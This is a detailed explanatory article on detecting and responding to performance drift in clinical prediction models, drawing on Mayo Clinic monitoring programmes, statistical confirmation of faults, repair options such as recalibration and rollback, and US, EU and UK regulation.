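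Clinicians may also compensate less dependably for model failures as models improve. When version 2 of the Epic model correctly flagged a patient, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before staff first showed that they suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. If those alerts stopped, staff would presumably still recognise most of these patients, but hours later. How well clinicians have done alongside weak models is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a strong one fails.

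The other explanation is that harm occurs and nobody records it. Wright and colleagues wanted to classify their 68 malfunctions by clinical impact but had insufficient data, even though the faults were known, the hospitals were willing to discuss them, and the researchers had carried out 92 interviews. At Brigham and Women's, users often knew about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders were mostly unaware of. Clinical impact is measured even less for learned models. Ansari and colleagues write that evaluation after launch has received little attention compared with testing beforehand, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) gives the scale of the gap in its title. It is very difficult to measure how much a failing device harms patients when nobody has established how they fare with a working one.

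We can't tell from the absence of reports which of these explanations is right, because we would expect no reports under either. Even on the most pessimistic assumption about harm, the hypothetical department would have too few extra deaths for staff to notice and report. The absence of reports does make it unlikely that drifting models regularly cause harm on a scale that staff at a single hospital would notice.

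Poor measurement is a good explanation for the thin record, and it has more direct support than compensation. The amiodarone and lead-test faults have known dates, counts and causes, and they went unnoticed for years. The case for compensation is inferred from studies that were not about failing models. The unmeasured harm is not necessarily large, though, since doctors may have ordered the test anyway for many of the patients whose lead and thyroid alerts were missing.

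The amiodarone fault could have helped to answer that question. For about two years, alerts continued for patients who had started the drug before November 2009 but not for those who had started later, at the same hospital and often under the same doctors. Comparing the two groups could have shown how many patients went without a thyroid test and whether any developed thyroid disease that went untreated, although the comparison would have had to account for how long each group had taken the drug. Wright and colleagues counted the alerts, but not the tests or the patients.

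## What should follow an alarm, and who is responsible for watching?

Once staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital knew that the amiodarone rule had failed, they repaired it in a day. A predictive model usually takes longer to repair, because staff can seldom tell the cause from the alarm alone and the wrong repair can do further damage. They should therefore start with checks that are quick and easy to undo, and change the model only if those don't explain the alarm.

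### Checking the data before the model

The first step after an alarm should be to check the data feed. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes Control Tower, a model at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota that predicts which inpatients will need palliative care. Of 14 errors in a sample from the team's records, 13 were faults in servers, databases or software, such as an overnight database update that ran late and spoiled the morning's scores. The other occurred because the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin that the model did not recognise, so troponin tests seemed to be gradually becoming rarer, as if medical practice had changed. The team linked the new code to the old input and did not change the model. Retraining would have taught the model that doctors now seldom order the test.

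If the feed is sound, staff need to confirm the fall in performance using recent patients with known outcomes, not the cases that set off the alarm. A CUSUM chart raises its alarm at the end of a bad run, so those cases will look bad whether or not the model has changed.

Among 100 new critical patients, the hypothetical emergency department would expect 10 misses from a model working normally and 20 from one whose miss rate had doubled. If staff treat 15 or more misses as confirmation of a fault, they will wrongly confirm about 7% of false alarms and overlook about 8% of real faults. With only 50 patients and a threshold of eight misses, those figures rise to 12% and 19%.

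At ten critical patients a day, the department needs ten days to collect 100 new cases, but it may not have to wait. If outcomes take 14 days to reach the record, the department has already treated about 140 critical patients who are not yet on the monitoring chart, and clinicians can read those patients' notes immediately. They should start from lists of deaths and intensive care admissions, because starting from the alerts would turn up mainly the patients the model caught.

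Comparing the date a decline began with a record of new tests, software upgrades and changes in clinical advice often helps staff find the cause. Control Tower's monitoring platform also ranks inputs by their importance to the model, so the team can check the most important drifting inputs first.

Some causes of failure become visible only when many cases are compared. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe an example from Mayo Clinic's radiology department, where an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing to produce any output. Each failure seemed unique when it was reported, but at the annual review the team compared them all and found that many involved images from a new type of CT scanner. Further checks showed that these images were often larger, and their slices thinner, than the algorithm could handle, and that the scanner itself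 was not at fault. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and started developing a new one.

### Choosing a repair

The right response depends on the cause. The times below are rough estimates for a hospital that has the necessary staff available.

| Response | What it fixes | Speed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | Nothing, but suits a false alarm or harmless shift | Immediate | A real fault goes on causing errors |
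| Warn users | Misplaced trust while data are old or incomplete | Minutes to hours | Staff overlook the warning, or still distrust the model after its repair |
| Change the threshold | Too many or too few alerts because all scores have moved | Hours, once staff know the size of the error | Displayed risks stay wrong |
| Recalibrate | Wrong risk levels when the ranking is still good | Days to weeks | Ranking errors remain, and some groups may benefit less |
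| Retrain | Changed links between inputs and outcomes | Weeks to months | Too few recent cases, or outcomes that treatment has altered |
| Roll back | A faulty update | Minutes to hours, if the old version still runs | Useless if the patients or tests have changed |
| Switch off | Any errors the model causes | Minutes | Patients lose the model's benefit |

Changing the threshold can be enough when equipment shifts all the scores. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrospective test of a breast cancer screening model. After a software update on the mammography machines altered the images, the share of women the unchanged model would have recalled for more tests tripled. The remedy was to set separate thresholds for each version of the machines' software, which works only if the hospital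 knows which version each machine is running.

Changing an alert threshold can flag the same patients as recalibrating the model. Suppose label shift doubles the number of critical cases in the hypothetical department from 10 to 20 a day. The true odds are then 2.11 times the predicted odds. Staff can multiply every patient's predicted odds by 2.11 and keep the 15% alert threshold, or they can lower the threshold to 7.7%. Both changes produce the same alerts, but lowering only the threshold leaves the displayed risks too low, along with any bed forecast that adds them up.

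The usual form of recalibration is

log-odds of new risk = a + b × log-odds of old risk.

In this example, a is ln 2.11, or 0.75, and b is 1. A value of b below 1 would make the predictions less extreme. Recalibration needs few outcomes because it estimates only one or two numbers. One week's 1,400 patients would be enough to estimate the new 10% rate of critical cases to within about 1.6 percentage points.

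Neither method helps if the model has become worse at ranking patients. If its sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.80 while its specificity stayed at 0.85, staff could lower the threshold until the model again caught 90% of critical patients, but false alerts would rise from 28.5 to about 52 a day. This estimate assumes that the scores in each outcome group follow bell curves of equal width.

Retraining can restore the ranking, but it needs far more data. A common rule of thumb for simple models is to have at least ten patients with the outcome per input. A model with 50 inputs would therefore need 500 critical patients. At ten a day, they would take 50 days to arrive, and the last of their outcomes would be known two weeks later. If the department retrained after 30 days instead, it would have 300 critical patients. If 2% of them were on dialysis, the model would have only six critical dialysis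 patients to learn from.

Adding older records gives the model more patients to learn from, but it can obscure the new pattern, as happened in Western Australia. In Toronto, updating the model on the latest 60 days of data worked best, but those data came from seven hospitals. More data will not correct for treatment feedback.

*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) points out that teams cannot correct some shifts until enough data from the new conditions have accumulated. In the first weeks of a new disease, a hospital may therefore have too little data to retrain its model. Even when it can retrain, the new version should first run silently beside the old one on patients it was not trained on. Collecting 100 critical cases for that test would take another ten days.

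Rolling back to an earlier version is much faster, but it corrects only faults that came with an update. The old version also has to work with current inputs. If the hospital changed its diagnosis codes in the same month as the update, rolling back could replace one fault with another. If a supplier runs the model, the old version may no longer be available, so a hospital should ask about this before signing the contract.

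### Why the fallback has to come first

Switching the model off takes minutes, but staff then need another way to decide who is seen first. A written fallback procedure should state which score or judgement replaces the model, who can switch the model off at night, and how everyone on duty will find out. If the department waits until an alarm to plan this, it has to either keep using a model it no longer trusts or leave nurses to triage without a plan.

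Mayo's radiology department measured a median turnaround of 19 minutes when specialists checked and corrected the artery algorithm's outlines, and 44 minutes when the algorithm failed and they fell back on drawing the outlines from scratch. The algorithm runs about 159 times a week. If the whole difference were working time, a complete outage would add about 66 hours of work a week, which is more than one full-time specialist could do.

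Staff also have to stay in practice at triaging without the tool. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists loss of skills among the harms researchers should measure. Nurses who have worked with the tool for years may be slower or less accurate without it, so a department could hold occasional drills with it switched off.

An emergency can weaken the response to an alarm just when a shift is most likely. Mayo's IT staff normally fixed technical faults in Control Tower the same day, but repairs took up to a week during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the clinic put some IT staff on temporary leave. A fallback that depends on the IT department may therefore be unavailable when it is needed.

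The Control Tower team prepared four kinds of message for clinicians. Blue meant the model was working normally, and green meant a minor change to the display. Yellow warned of a possible problem, such as scores that were a day old, and left clinicians to decide whether to use them. Red told clinicians to stop using the model, for example because an input was missing. A day-old score can still be useful for planning palliative care, but in triage the same fault would warrant a red message.

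The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends that each model have a named steward and that a board of clinical, data, IT and safety leaders oversee it. DiMe suggests responses that escalate from pausing the model to recalibrating it to retiring it. Naming one person is a simple way to keep an alarm from going to a group where everyone expects someone else to act.

### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

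Davis and colleagues combine four approaches in their maintenance framework. Preventive work aims to build models less sensitive to shift. Preemptive work means tracking planned changes, such as new codes, and adjusting the affected models beforehand. Responsive work means monitoring data and performance, and reactive work means investigating user complaints. Health systems have long relied on complaints by default. Davis and colleagues would keep them as a last resort, because patients may already be at risk by the time a clinician notices a problem.

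Preemptive work takes little effort for any one change, but someone has to know which models use which inputs and servers. In November 2019, a scheduled server restart at Mayo took Control Tower offline. The team wasn't expecting it because nobody had told them about the schedule.

The two Mayo programmes rely mainly on responsive work, with different amounts of automation.

| | Control Tower | Radiology |
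|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One palliative care model, about 80,000 predictions a day | 17 image algorithms, over 10,000 runs a week |
| What staff track | Risk scores, 126 inputs, missing values, number of predictions | Number of runs, failures, scanner settings, patient characteristics, users' reactions |
| How often | Every Monday and Thursday | Automatic alerts daily, dashboards weekly, full review yearly |
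| Who does it | Four data scientists, each for a month at a time | IT staff, the radiology AI team and users |
| Published cost | Six months to build, then 5 to 10 minutes a check | None |
| Comparison with true outcomes | No | For three algorithms, against outlines that staff have corrected |

For Control Tower, two checks a week take 9 to 17 hours a year, not counting time spent investigating problems. The person who built the model does not take a turn doing the checks, because their job is to retrain it when necessary.

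This light monitoring has two limits. A fault that begins just after Thursday's check can go unnoticed until Monday. In the hypothetical emergency department, about 40 critical patients would arrive in those four days, so a triage model would also need automatic alerts. The team also never tracked outcomes. It had planned to record which patients received palliative care, but that required a separate data connection, and other projects took priority. Faust reports that the predicted risks stayed mostly consistent for two years, which is reassuring about the data but does not rule out concept drift.

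The team also had no fixed threshold for acting on drift. One person might dismiss a 5% change in an input that another considered urgent, so they discussed such changes by email. This may be sensible for a small team that knows its model, but it would be hard to repeat in a hospital with dozens of models and changing staff.

In radiology, the simplest measure, the number of times each algorithm ran per week, was among the most useful. Two algorithms dropped to zero. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, stopped because someone had changed the description attached to the scans and the software no longer recognised them, so the team updated its routing rules. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped receiving images after changes elsewhere in the computer system. The team retired it because a suitable alternative was already in use. Before the programme expanded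 in 2024, the department often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them.

Both programmes belong to the same large academic institution, which builds its own models and employs its own data scientists. They are good evidence that monitoring can be routine, but a small hospital that bought its model could not easily copy them.

### How common monitoring is

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. The share of tools actually monitored may differ from 9%, because a manufacturer may fail to carry out its plan and a hospital may monitor a product whose maker has none. The figure also excludes models that never go through the FDA.

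Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the model after launch. Some projects may have had such oversight without reporting it, so Yesil's conclusion that it was "entirely absent" goes too far. Twelve studies are also weak evidence about hospitals in general, and such oversight does exist in places, including Mayo's radiology programme.

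There is little published evidence. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and included only 18 studies of clinical AI after development. Only some covered monitoring in live use, mostly in radiology and in high-income countries. The search left out vendors' and hospitals' own reports, so it would have missed programmes not written up for a journal. Monitoring led to action more readily where the hospital had already linked it to a procedure for correcting the model.

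ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI* makes the stronger claim that no clinical AI models are regularly tested during use. ARPA-H is a US government agency that funds health research, and PRECISE-AI is its programme to detect and correct failing models automatically. The claim is too strong, since a committee monitored the model in the Swedish ambulance trial. But ARPA-H is probably right that most hospitals still depend on doctors to notice when a model gets worse.

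PRECISE-AI funds work in five areas. The first is automatically extracting each patient's true outcome from hospital records. The second is continuously monitoring models, which includes finding the cause of a decline in performance and suggesting or making a correction. The other three are communicating a model's uncertainty to clinicians, sharing data between institutions, and independently testing everything the programme produces.

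The first area could matter most for emergency care, because it could shorten the label delay. The plan to correct models without human oversight is riskier, because treatment feedback could lead the software to change a model that was working well. The programme's page describes aims but no results, so it is too early to say whether automatic correction is safe.

### What the rules require

In the United States, the FDA can approve some changes to a model in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their risks. It also proposes criteria for an acceptable update, which the FDA reviews. If the manufacturer later retrains the model as the plan describes, it does not need a new application. Advance approval can shorten the repair, but it does not require anyone to check whether the model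 needs one.

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices* lists "triggers for reassessment" among the topics and notes that the request set no new expectations. Yoo and Bailey write in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that earlier draft guidance had described monitoring performance over a product's whole life. Draft guidance is not binding, and ARPA-H's programme page says there is no requirement to update a model whose performance has declined.

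The European Union's AI Act classes systems for emergency patient triage and for dispatching emergency services as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use them must monitor their operation, tell the maker about risks and, if necessary, stop using them.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). The main high-risk obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws regulate (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The law did not postpone the chapter containing the maker's duty to monitor. But that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the law did postpone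 the rules that define them, so the duty is unlikely to have much effect before those dates. EU medical device law already requires device makers to monitor their products after sale.

The same amendments extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could make it easier to check whether a model has become worse for a particular ethnic group.

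In Great Britain, regulations that took effect in June 2025 require makers of medical devices to have a surveillance plan. The British device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, hosted the expert group whose views Rotalinti and colleagues report. The group recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients, but this advice has no legal force.

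None of these rules sets a maximum detection delay or a minimum sensitivity for a triage model. The closest requirements are deadlines for reporting serious incidents, generally 30 days for manufacturers in the United States and 15 days in the EU and Great Britain, with less time for the most urgent cases. The reporting period starts when the manufacturer learns of the incident, so it may never start for drift, which seldom produces a single identifiable malfunction.

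A single legal limit might not work well, because a five-point fall in sensitivity has different consequences for a cardiac arrest model than for a bed forecast. Regulators could still require each manufacturer to state the smallest decline its monitoring would detect and how long detection would take at a hospital of a given size. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* leaves the choice of which measures should trigger action to future research.

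*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, recommends re-evaluating every model in clinical use at least once a year, and more often where a failure would be more dangerous. A yearly check would be far too slow for the hypothetical department. If the miss rate doubled at a random point in the year, about 180 extra critical patients would be missed, on average, before the next review.

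### Vendor or hospital?

In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) writes that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is not always clear in practice, and proposes how to divide these duties over a model's life. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association has published a brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The proposal and the brief are both recommendations, so for now responsibility depends largely on each hospital's contract.

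One argument for making the vendor responsible for monitoring is that a vendor with many customers could pool their outcomes and detect a faulty update much sooner than any one hospital could. The vendor also has the training data and the code, which a hospital often needs to retrain the model or even find out which inputs matter. And it would be wasteful for hundreds of hospitals to build the same monitoring system.

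A vendor can easily miss a local fault. If the model's miss rate doubles from 10% to 20% at one of 100 equally busy hospitals, the pooled rate rises only to 10.1%. The cause may be a new laboratory code or a renamed scan, which local staff can discover with a phone call. The hospital also has the outcome data, which it may be unable or unwilling to share with the vendor. A vendor also has a commercial reason to choose outcome definitions that make its model look good, a concern that has already arisen with Epic's first sepsis model.

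Hospitals have their own conflicts of interest, since managers who bought an expensive tool may be reluctant to report that it has stopped working. Many hospitals also lack the staff to monitor one. Davis and colleagues call for practical advice that both small community hospitals and large academic centres can follow.

A shared service could combine some of the advantages. The radiology societies favour registries that collect results from many sites, which can help each hospital find local causes and give developers data for improvements. Another option is a federated service, which can compare sites while each keeps its own patient data. Luis and colleagues tested a platform of this kind for chest X-rays, but so far only on old images.

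The hospital is better placed to check the data feed, record outcomes and switch the model off, since it is responsible for the patients and can act the same night. Watching performance pooled across hospitals, announcing every update in advance and keeping the previous version available are better left to the vendor. A contract can specify these tasks and how quickly the vendor must respond to an alarm. This division works least well for a small hospital whose vendor does not collect outcomes, because the hospital's own cases accumulate so slowly. A shared service may be such a hospital's only practical way to monitor performance, although its staff can still check the data feed every day.
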